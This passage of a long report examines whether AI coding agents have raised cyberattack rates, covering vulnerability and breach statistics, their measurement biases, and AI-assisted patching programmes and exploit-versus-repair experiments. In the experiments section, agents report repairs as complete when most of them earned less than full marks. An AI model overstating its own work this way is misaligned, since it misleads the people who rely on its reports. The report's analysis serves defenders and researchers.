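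GTIG's total is lower than CISA's partly because it covers fewer old flaws. Greig describes the 141 as flaws "disclosed and exploited" during the eight months. If attackers first used a flaw disclosed in 2022 in March 2026, CISA could add it to the catalog, but GTIG's total would not include it. This rule also makes GTIG's 2026 figure look low next to 2025's, because attackers had up to a year to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2025 for it to count, and at most eight months for one disclosed in 2026.

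### The trend before 2025

The growth in disclosures began long before 2026. Greig reports CISA figures showing that annual submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The next table compares disclosures with three counts of exploitation. The figures for all CVEs up to 2025 are approximate readings from Zero Day Clock's chart, and those for CISA's additions in 2023 and 2024 come from Digit.fyi.

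| Year | CVEs published | Added to CISA's catalog | Newly listed on the combined lists | GTIG's zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20,000 | – | 479 | – |
| 2022 | 25,000 | – | 504 | – |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 187 | 623 | 100 |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 185 | 868 | 78 |
| 2025 | 49,000 | 245 | 852 | 90 |
| 2026 so far | Over 100,000 by November 18 | 324 by November 27 | 674 by the end of August | About 88 by the end of August |

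The three measures of exploitation often moved in different directions. In 2024, the combined lists grew by 39%, CISA's additions hardly changed and zero-days fell. In 2025, CISA's additions rose by about a third, but the combined lists shrank slightly. A one-year change in any single measure is therefore weak evidence of a general trend.

New entries on the combined lists averaged 71 a month in 2025 and 84 a month in the first eight months of 2026, a rise of 19%. That is slightly faster than the average growth of about 15% a year between 2021 and 2025. GTIG's figures for the same months show an increase of 67%.

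The types of software on each list may explain much of this. Tools and plug-ins for building websites account for nearly a third of the 2026 entries on the combined lists, and their number has risen from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8. Operating system entries barely changed, from 6.9 a month to 7.3. Microsoft and Cisco are among the vendors with the most entries in CISA's catalog. If attackers have mainly increased their use of high-risk flaws in business software, hundreds of website plug-ins on a longer list would hide most of the change.

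Better detection has also made the longer lists grow. CrowdSec, whose free software detects attacks on about 500,000 servers, became a source for VulnCheck's list in 2025 and was soon among the biggest contributors of first reports. Some flaws it reported in 2025 would probably have gone unrecorded in 2021, even if attackers had used them in the same way.

### How an average delay can be negative

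These lists also record when exploitation began, so they can be used to measure how long organisations had to install a patch. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch was released, on average. A few early attacks alone can make the mean negative, so this figure does not show that attackers usually have a week's head start.

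The mean time from patch to first exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. In a hypothetical set of five flaws, attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and the others 1, 3, 5 and 16 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, while the median, or middle value, is 3 days. If attackers had secretly used the first flaw for 160 days before the patch instead of 60, the mean would be −27 days and the median would still be 3.

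Mandiant's mean time to exploit is negative only because of zero-days, so they matter a great deal. But the mean doesn't show how long a typical organisation has to update, and a median or the share of flaws exploited within a certain time is more useful for that.

In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked began within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec. Rapid7 followed 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, and gives the average delay as three days for high-severity flaws. If that average is a mean, few of the delays can have been long. The 29% of cases that came after the first week would alone add at least two days to the mean, unless zero-days with negative delays offset them. The average may instead be a median.

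Other measurements range from hours to months:

| Source | Flaws measured | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Patch | Mean of −7 days |
| Rapid7 | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in July to September 2026 | Disclosure | Average of 3 days, 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 flaws that it saw attackers use between late 2024 and mid-2026 | CVE publication | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
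| VulnCheck | All flaws added to its list in January to June 2026 | CVE publication | Median of 80 days |

CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) measures attacks on working servers, not decoys. CrowdSec can detect attacks on a new flaw once it has released a rule for spotting them. If its staff first write rules for the flaws they expect attackers to use soon, the sample will contain a larger share of quickly exploited flaws than a full list would.

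VulnCheck's median is so much longer mainly because its list includes old flaws. A flaw from 2021 that attackers first use in 2026 counts as a five-year delay. Counting it this way may be correct, but the resulting median is of little use to a clinic deciding how soon to install this month's update.

StackHawk, a company that sells security testing software, quotes an older Google analysis of n-days, in which attackers exploited 12% of the flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The difference between that 29% and Rapid7's 71% can't be read as a change over time, because Google left out zero-days and Rapid7 looked only at serious flaws, which attackers probably exploit sooner.

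### A shorter median without faster attackers

VulnCheck used one method for both years, so its figures are better for judging change. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

The median delay can fall even if attackers exploit fewer flaws immediately, as long as they also exploit fewer very old ones. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200, so the change in the median must have come mostly from flaws older than a month.

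The median delay can fall without attackers becoming faster. Suppose they choose flaws at random from everything ever disclosed. If the number of new disclosures doubles, more of the flaws they choose will be recent, and the median delay will fall. The surge in disclosures in 2026 probably had some effect of this kind.

KBY Technologies' figures on old flaws can mislead in a similar way. By its count, flaws numbered in 2023 or earlier made up 22.3% of CISA's additions in 2025 and 13% in 2026. But the 2025 figure covers flaws that were roughly two or more years old, while the 2026 figure covers only those roughly three or more years old, so we would expect a smaller share in 2026 even if nothing had changed.

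### Why new flaws can show only short delays

A flaw disclosed a month ago cannot yet have a delay of two years. This obvious fact distorts many charts of time to exploit. Suppose that attackers always exploit 30 flaws from each batch of disclosures: 10 within a month, 10 during the rest of the first year and 10 later. Their behaviour never changes, but an analyst who looks at three batches today will see this:

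| When the batch came out | Exploited within a month | Exploited later in the first year | Exploited after that | Share of known cases that took under a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many years ago | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| A year ago | 10 | 10 | None yet | 50% |
| A month ago | 10 | None yet | None yet | 100% |

A chart of the last column would appear to show attackers becoming three times as likely to strike within a month.

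Tom's Hardware describes a Zero Day Clock chart with this problem. The chart includes only flaws known to have been exploited. Among these, about 24% of the flaws from 2025 were still unexploited six weeks after disclosure, compared with none from 2026. A flaw from March 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 will be missing from the chart until then, when it will appear as a slow case.

For the earliest years on such charts, by contrast, delays can look too long. Resilient Cyber reports that the dashboard's median delay was 771 days for flaws from 2018 and 84 days for those from 2021. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. If attackers used a flaw that year but the first surviving record dates from 2021, it will look as if they waited three years. Jericho also complains that the project did not clearly define "exploit". The delay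 would differ depending on whether the word means a demonstration, a working attack tool or an actual attack.

A negative mean delay for recent flaws could become positive as slower cases come in. StackHawk accepts that recent delays are biased downwards, but wrongly argues that this bias can't produce a negative average. Missing data can't create a zero-day, but it can give zero-days too much weight in the mean. In the earlier example, the mean was −7 days. If attackers exploit a sixth flaw two years after its patch, the mean rises to about +116 days, while the median rises only from 3 to 4 days.

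A fairer way to compare old and new flaws is to track each for the same amount of time. A newer Zero Day Clock chart does this by counting only attacks within 90 days of a flaw's publication. By its count, attackers exploited about 270 of every 10,000 critical-severity flaws in that time, and 92 of every 10,000 high-severity flaws. Better detection could still raise the recent figures.

VulnCheck's 31-day count is close to this method, and it shows little sign of faster exploitation up to June. CISA's catalog shows much the same for a slightly later period. Rosendahl found that CISA had added 29% of the listed 2026 flaws on the day they were published, only about two percentage points more than for 2025. The true change may be even smaller, because CISA will keep adding 2026 flaws long after their publication, and each late addition will lower the 29%.

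Neither measure covers October and November, when CISA's additions ran at almost twice the previous year's rate. Flaws disclosed after early September have not yet been public for 90 days, so a fair comparison for the autumn won't be possible until 2027.

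## Attacks, breaches and losses

The React flaw CVE-2025-55182 is one entry on a list of exploited vulnerabilities, but the operator of Bissa Scanner alone used it to break into more than 900 sites. To find out whether attacks have become more frequent, we have to count victims. Nobody has a full list of victims either, so the best evidence comes from firms that investigate breaches and from ransomware gangs that publicly claim them.

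### A larger share or a larger number

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurance brokers. It counts a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Of the breaches not caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, 31% began with an exploited flaw in the year to October 2025, up from 20% the year before. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 editions.

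That doesn't tell us whether the number of such breaches rose. Suppose a group of clinics had 100 breaches last year, 20 of them through exploited flaws. These invented figures show three things that could happen next:

| | Breaches through exploited flaws | Other breaches | Total | Share through exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Other methods decline | 20 | 45 | 65 | 31% |
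| Exploitation increases | 36 | 80 | 116 | 31% |
| Everything doubles | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

The share rises to 31% in the second row even though the clinics had fewer breaches. In the last row, breaches double but the share stays the same. Agents could cause this, because they can help with phishing and stolen passwords as well as with exploits.

Verizon's dataset grew to more than 22,000 breaches from the 12,195 that ASIS International gives for the previous edition. This 80% increase doesn't measure a rise in crime, because Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs.

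The bulk collection may also have raised the share, since one campaign exploiting a single flaw often has hundreds of victims. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of the roughly 20,000 breaches in the sample came from a few such campaigns, removing them would lower the share from 31% to 23%. Verizon estimates its random error at under one percentage point, but that margin doesn't account for changes in which breaches reach the sample.

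The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw also depends on which industries are in the sample. It was 38% at manufacturers and 20% in healthcare, so a sample with more manufacturers would have a higher overall share even if neither industry's share changed.

The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which a criminal talks someone into helping, often by phone. Without that change, the share would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, so credentials matter more than the 13% figure suggests.

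### Why investigators disagree

Other firms report how the incidents in their own cases began. IBM (2026) found that 40% of the incidents it observed in 2025 began with exploitation, and Security Boulevard's *IBM X-Force Report Surfaces Increased Exploitation of Public-Facing Apps* (2026) gives IBM's share for valid credentials as 32%. The next table adds Mandiant's figures and the Rapid7 and Beazley Security results mentioned earlier.

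| Firm | Cases | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with a stolen or valid login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% |
| Mandiant | Investigations in 2025 with a known way in | 32% | 9% |
| IBM | Incidents in 2025 | 40% | 32% |
| Rapid7 | Incident response cases in 2025 | – | 43.9% |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware cases, July to September 2026 | 28% | 47% |

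The firms report roughly similar shares of intrusions that began with an exploited flaw, but very different shares that began with a login. They have different customers and also categorize cases differently. If a caller persuades a help desk to reset a password and then logs in, one firm may record the case as a phone scam and another as the use of a valid account. Mandiant has a separate category, about 10% of its cases, for intruders who took over access from another group. The first group may have exploited a flaw to get in, so Mandiant's 32% figure for exploited flaws could understate the role of exploitation.

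Ransomware makes up very different shares of IBM's and Verizon's samples. According to Security Boulevard, attackers deployed malware in 41% of IBM's cases, and 18% of those malware cases involved ransomware, or about 7% of all cases. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, but acknowledges that its sample may contain too much ransomware because so many cases are easy to find.

Verizon and Mandiant also disagree about the trend. Exploits only recently became the most common way for attackers to break in, according to Verizon, but they have ranked first in Mandiant's data for six years in a row. At least among Mandiant's customers, exploits led well before criminals had coding agents.

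### What IBM's 44% measures

IBM's announcement also reported a 44% increase in attacks that began with the exploitation of a public-facing application, meaning software that anyone on the internet can reach. IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026) says that the trend comes from the company's own incident response and investigations, so the figure describes IBM's caseload rather than attacks worldwide. IBM gives no number of cases for either year.

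It is also unclear whether the 44% is an increase in the number of such attacks or in their share of all attacks. If it is an increase in share, 40% in 2025 implies about 28% in 2024. CyberScoop's *Attackers stick with effective intrusion points, valid credentials and exploits* gives the 2024 share as 30%, while a summary by IBM (2025) gives it as 25%. Reaching 40% would be an increase of a third from 30%, or of 60% from 25%.

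If the 44% is instead a rise in the number of cases, IBM's total caseload could have either grown or shrunk. It must have grown by about 8% if the starting share was 30%, or shrunk by 10% if it was 25%.

IBM has also given more than one explanation for the increase. The announcement mentions missing login checks and AI-enabled discovery of flaws, while IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) attributes it to attacks on software supply chains. The comparison ends in December 2025, months before the strongest agents appeared.

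### Victims named by ransomware gangs

Many gangs run leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen data to put pressure on them. Several trackers count these claims, and they report record or near-record numbers in 2026:

- Comparitech, a technology research site, counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September, the most in any quarter, as Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports.
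- Check Point also found a record number of victims in that quarter, according to Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*.
- The security firm NCC counted 1,073 victims in August, the highest month of 2026 up to then, according to Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*.

*The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that Emsisoft, which sells antivirus software, also saw new highs in the third quarter. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because trackers that read the same leak sites will repeat the same false claims.

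Ransomware trackers don't agree on the numbers, either. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives almost 3,000 attacks for the quarter in which Comparitech counted 2,627, a difference of up to 14%. IBM found that publicly disclosed victims rose by roughly 12% in 2025. Comparing one tracker's figure for one year with another tracker's figure for the next could therefore show a rise of that size when none had happened.

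Leak sites also leave out many victims who pay, and Mandiant warns that they are skewed towards those who refuse. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, continuing a decline in payments. If gangs named every victim who refused and none who paid, a rise in the share refusing from 60% to 69% would increase the number of named victims by 15%, even if the total number of victims stayed the same.

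*Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims, which a count based on victims' own announcements would miss. But gangs can invent or exaggerate claims, and undisclosed ones are harder to check. A "ransomware" victim also may not have had any files locked. Mandiant sees a shift towards stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. In 2025, encrypting victims' data dropped out of the ten most common attack techniques Mandiant observed.

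The number of extortion groups has grown faster than the number of victims. IBM identified 109 groups in 2025, up 49% from 73. The number of victims rose only 12%, so the average group had about a quarter fewer victims. Davison reports that the ten largest groups' share of observed activity fell below half in the third quarter of 2026, a record low.

We might see this if AI let less capable criminals start their own operations. But according to Mandiant, police action and internal disputes broke up large groups such as LockBit and ALPHV. Their former members could have started or joined smaller groups, so new names on leak sites may belong to existing criminals.

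### Losses

Financial losses are an even poorer guide to frequency, because a few cases make up most of the total. Verizon's review of 2025 describes a ransomware attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and caused £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in damage. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875, so this one attack cost as much as roughly 18,000 median ransoms. If it had failed, the year's total losses would have been far lower for the same number of attacks.

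The median ransom fell from $150,000 the year before, while ransomware grew from 44% to 48% of breaches. Both changes might be partly due to attacks costing less to carry out, which makes smaller organisations worth attacking. Better backups could also lower the median by letting victims refuse high demands. The median ransom can therefore fall while attacks increase, and it excludes the cost of repairs and lost business.

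### Counts with a known population

None of these series includes the number of organisations that could have become victims. Insurers can calculate a rate because they know how many policies they have sold. If claims rise from 20 to 25 per 1,000 policies, the insurer's growth can't explain the increase. But an insurer that turns away badly protected customers, or makes them add a second login step, will receive fewer claims per policy than if it covered average businesses. Small losses may also go unreported, because the customer has to pay the first part of any claim.

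National surveys, such as the UK government's survey of businesses, avoid this selection by sampling organisations, but respondents can report only the attacks that somebody noticed. If the definition of an attack includes phishing emails, a company whose staff learn to recognise them may report more attacks while suffering fewer breaches. The most relevant survey figure would be the share of businesses that suffered an intrusion, but intrusions are so rare that measuring a change in that share requires a very large sample.

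Reports to police and regulators in principle cover the whole country, but the number filed depends on whether victims expect help and whether the law requires a report. A new legal duty to report can double that number even if attacks do not increase.

### Familiar causes or late data

Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) argues that breaches in data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft still have well-known causes: exploited flaws, stolen passwords and accounts with more access than they need. It argues that AI speeds up phishing, malware and ransomware without changing how breaches happen. Verizon's researchers attribute the growth in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Hemenway quotes Alton Kizziah, who runs Beazley Security, as saying that AI had not made "the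 attacker's job fundamentally different" in the second quarter of 2026.

This is good evidence against a wave of entirely new kinds of attack. It is weaker evidence about frequency, because when an agent guesses a password or exploits an unpatched server, the breach still has a familiar cause. If agents doubled the number of attacks of every existing type, a list of causes would look the same as before. Kizziah also said that AI-assisted attacks were becoming more frequent and more effective.

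The data may instead be too old. Verizon (2026) says its figures predate the latest advances in frontier models. Investigators also need time to find intrusions before they can count them. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. A typical spying operation that began in early September 2026 would be detected in January 2027.

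Annual reports average any recent change with the months before it. Suppose that attacks through exploited flaws doubled at the start of September 2026 and nothing else changed. If Verizon keeps the same reporting year, its next edition will cover November 2025 to October 2026 and include only two months of the higher rate. The number of such breaches over the year would rise by 17%, and their share of all breaches would go from 31% to about 34%, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

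Delay can explain missing evidence only for a limited time, though. If attack rates rose substantially in the autumn of 2026 and stayed high, the rise should be clear in most of these series by the end of 2027.

### Which figures would move first

The delay differs greatly from one series to another:

| Series | Latest figures cover | Where a lasting rise from September 2026 would appear |
|---|---|---|
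| Leak sites | July to September 2026 | The autumn's counts, once victims refuse to pay |
| Beazley Security's quarterly cases | July to September 2026 | Mainly the figures for October to December |
| Mandiant and IBM | January to December 2025 | The 2027 editions, diluted by eight earlier months |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | The 2027 edition, diluted by ten earlier months |

Blocked attacks and attempts on decoys should rise before leak-site counts do, because neither requires a successful break-in. Incident responders' caseloads should rise next. Leak sites take longer because a gang must first steal the data and usually gives the victim time to pay. In the Oracle campaign, Mandiant dates the first successful break-ins to August 2025 and the extortion emails to September. Insurance claims, surveys and annual reports would come after leak-site counts.

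By this test, some of the faster series rose in the second half of 2026. Leak sites had a record quarter, CISA's additions to its catalog nearly doubled from July onwards, and Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Responders at Palo Alto Networks also had more work by December. It is too early to check these increases against the slower series.

The record number of victims named on leak sites is weak evidence that attacks have accelerated. The number was already increasing in 2025, and a series that grows by 12% a year will keep setting records without any change in its trend. Stronger evidence would be growth well above 12% for several quarters on the same tracker, together with more claims per policy at insurers that had not changed their rules.

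## What the same tools do for defenders

When Mailroom's vendor releases a patch, every clinic that uses the program stays exposed until it installs the patch, so an attacker who has an exploit sooner can reach more clinics. Suppose 300 clinics use Mailroom, and 95% are still unpatched after a day and 40% after four weeks. An attacker who needs four weeks to write an exploit can reach 120 clinics, but one whose agent writes it in a day can reach 285. To limit the faster attacker to 120, 60% of the clinics would have to install the patch on the first day.

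Faster exploit development therefore won't necessarily cause more breaches if clinics also update faster. Writing the patch sooner helps against an attacker who already knows about the flaw and can use it as a zero-day until the patch comes out, but it doesn't help in this example, because the attacker develops the exploit from the patch.

### From a report to a patch

Before fixing a reported flaw, a vendor has to confirm that it is real and decide how urgent it is. Agents can do much of this for a company's own code. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a tool called Codex Security that determines whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The tool then drafts and tests a patch, and people decide whether to apply it.

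Reports to open-source projects move more slowly because Anthropic has people check many of its findings before it sends them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so attackers might also be able to find such flaws during the delay. Claude's severity ratings are also a poor guide to what maintainers should fix first. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

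Companies have patched their own code much faster than volunteers have patched open-source projects. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that point, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

Anthropic also said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it will rise as the slower cases are patched.

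Many open-source projects have few people to do the work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year in 94% of the widely used projects studied. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, according to Anthropic's dashboard, so they have already seen the reports for most of the bugs that remain unpatched. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says the backlog has forced some bug-reporting programmes to close.

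Google, which has a large staff and ample funding, uses AI to find, sort and patch flaws in Chrome, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that two successive versions of the browser fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 combined. Google is also trying two security releases a week instead of one, because attackers can study a fix in Chrome's public source code before users receive it.

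### Attack and repair on the same flaws

If agents were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, defenders would have an advantage at least until the patch was released. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested this in October by having agents both exploit and repair the same 209 disclosed memory flaws. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the visible signs of the known exploit, and a repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and no longer showed those signs.

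| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repairs minus attacks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +6.7 |

The result for GPT-5.3-Codex is inconclusive. After adjustment for the many flaws that came from the same projects, the true difference could be from about 2 points in favour of attack to 15 in favour of repair.

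GPT-5.3-Codex looks better for defenders mainly because it succeeded at fewer attacks. GPT-5.5, a later model in the same harness, completed 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. If that pattern held for other models, progress would help attackers more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The type of flaw also mattered. Twenty of the flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 and repaired 11. One possible reason is that an attacker needs to find only one moment when the program misuses the memory, while a defender has to work out which parts of the program may still need it.

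Disclosed flaws have public patches that a model may have seen in training, so Heldt and colleagues also built five test environments with no public solution. Four involved real flaws the researchers had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth involved a protocol variant they constructed. Seven combinations of model and harness had up to three hours per task, and the researchers' own test programs scored each result from 0 to 1.

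| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Agents scored higher on repair in two environments and higher on attack in three. The gap between the scores doesn't measure an attacker's advantage, because the two tasks are graded differently. An agent attacking Mailroom could earn full marks with one document that takes over the server. An agent repairing Mailroom would have to block that document and similar ones while still letting patients upload ordinary files. If its patch broke ordinary uploads, it could score zero even if it fixed the flaw.

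The 209-flaw comparison has a similar problem, although it counts successes instead of giving partial credit. Its test for attackers was probably much easier than ExploitGym's, where GPT-5.5 had to run code without permission and succeeded on 13.4% of flaws. Its test for repairs was also fairly easy, since a patch only had to stop the known exploit.

Blocking the original exploit often isn't enough. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals between code changes during which the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them, about 18%, another exploit succeeded. Some intervals captured unfinished work, and many came from the same session, so this doesn't mean that 18% of finished patches fail.

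In a related experiment, attacking agents could read each new patch and respond to it. They won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to build or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds closely enough to tell what happened to the patch, so the 115 wins don't show that attackers bypassed 115 patches.

Agents were also unreliable judges of their own repairs. In the nonpublic environments, nine of 12 repairs that an agent reported as complete earned less than full marks. Codex Security's totals therefore call for caution. Between March and June, people marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, while automatic checks marked more than 500,000. The larger figure could include incomplete repairs, as well as flaws that disappeared when somebody rewrote the code for another reason.

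These experiments measure how well agents perform set tasks, whereas a real vendor can spend more than three hours on a patch and have a programmer review it. The experiments also don't count attacks or prevented breaches. Even if an agent repairs 178 flaws, users are protected only after they install the patches.

### Getting patches installed

Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw from CISA's catalog, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%, so the 43-day median probably leaves out most of them. Verizon blames the slowdown on the growing number of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median organisation had 50% more to patch. These data end in late 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so the surge can't have caused the slowdown.

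Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it in these records stayed at nine days. This figure and the 43 days could both be right, because Qualys appears to count each flaw on each machine separately. For example, an organisation that patches 99 of its 100 machines within nine days and the last one on day 43 would fit both.

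Qualys found that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Over a longer period, the number of cases still open at 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million, even though the share fell from about 45% to 35%. Some of that growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines. Abbasi concludes that people can't keep up and that organisations need automated patching, a conclusion that also suits the company's business.

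Agents can help by testing an update on a copy of a clinic's system or working out which machines need it first. But much of the delay comes from waiting for approvals and scheduled maintenance, and agents can't make the clinic willing to take its records offline on a busy morning. Automatic updates avoid some of this delay without an agent. Android Authority describes a method that lets Chrome apply critical updates without a full restart.

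However, organisations that install updates faster will be the first victims if attackers poison an update, as UNC6780 did with software packages. A clinic that waits a few days may avoid a poisoned update but stay vulnerable to an exploit built from a genuine patch.

Some machines never receive the update. About 9% of the cases in Qualys's data, roughly 47 million, had no prospect of a fix in the near term. Qualys doesn't say how many involve old equipment rather than forgotten servers or owners who chose not to update. If a clinic's Mailroom server is too old to run the patched version, even a perfect patch from the vendor's agent won't help. The clinic could still reduce the risk by disconnecting the server from the internet or filtering the documents that reach it.

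### Early access for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by offering their strongest models to vetted organisations first. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The project's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In October, Anthropic expanded its wider programme for security professionals into three levels of access, with fewer automatic refusals for approved users.

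OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak and has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. OpenAI says the intended users include local governments, community banks, critical infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers.

Firefox is the clearest example of the benefits of early access. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview. The record for other open-source software is harder to assess. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they couldn't check.

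OpenAI's Patch the Planet project tries to speed up open-source repairs by providing people as well as models. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check an agent's findings before the maintainers see them, and then write the fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers of 19 projects had accepted 37 patches after the five-day first sprint. The engineers also added tests that could catch later mistakes.

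That is about two patches per project, compared with an average of more than seven reports per project from Anthropic. Trail of Bits now offers selected projects a week of an engineer's time. Doing the same for all 680 projects on Anthropic's list would take 15 engineers about a year. A large AI company could afford that, but many of the projects would need more than a week.

The head start may not last that long. If AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, attackers could have gotten an open model of similar ability between August and November. That would have been enough time for Mozilla but not for most of the volunteer projects.

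### The short run and the long run

Anthropic argues that attackers may gain at first, while people find flaws faster than they patch them, but that software will eventually become much safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells models that can find and patch flaws, but both parts of it have some independent support.

The evidence about the short run is stronger, and it favours attackers. Agents have turned patches into exploits within hours, while organisations take weeks to install the patches. The maintainer quoted by Schneier on Security didn't need the patch to get an exploit. Attackers also reached BeyondTrust's customers within days of disclosure, though they may not have used agents.

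Defenders' long-run advantage comes partly from timing. A developer can have an agent search new code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and the number of old flaws is finite, although better models keep finding more. A patch can also protect every user who installs it, even from attackers nobody knew about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for hackers with working exploits. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The timing suggests that one patch broke several teams' exploits, though they may have withdrawn for other reasons.

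Agents could also make strong but laborious defences practical. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) discusses 16 such tasks. One is rewriting old programs in languages that prevent memory errors. Another is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or protocol meets its specification. Specialists have done this for TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, but for few other standards because it takes so much expert work. Ciocarlie and colleagues discuss what agents might do but don't measure results. Bajaj and colleagues tried agent-written rewrites, and another agent still found several flaws per library on average.

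Defenders may not benefit as much as attackers from better agents. An exploit is easy to check, as Ciocarlie and colleagues point out, but a repair has no equally simple test. The 92 intervals in which a second exploit succeeded illustrate this problem. Formal verification could narrow the gap, but only for properties that somebody has specified.

Even if defenders win in the long run, the transition could last longer than the surge in discoveries. Suppose a project receives 50 valid reports a month and can fix 30. After a year it has 240 unfixed flaws. If reports then fall to 10 a month, it will need another year to clear the backlog, and its users will need more time to install the patches.

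The transition will also end at different times for different users. Someone whose browser updates itself may already be safer than they were in 2025. A clinic that can't update its Mailroom server gains nothing from later patches, and every exploit an agent writes for its old version will keep working.

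## Why the trends are hard to attribute to AI

Suppose attackers broke into 100 clinics last year and 140 this year, while coding agents improved a great deal. The number of break-ins that agents caused this year is 140 minus the number that would have happened without them. Nobody can observe that second number, and last year's 100 is a poor estimate of it. Without agents, attackers might have broken into 120 clinics this year, or 80. Agents would have caused 20 break-ins in the first case and 60 in the second, which is more than the whole increase of 40.

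Medical researchers deal with this problem by withholding a treatment from randomly chosen patients. RAND similarly gave chatbots to only half of the participants in its trial. Nobody can withhold agents from randomly chosen criminals, so analysts have to work from records kept for other purposes.

### What the records leave out

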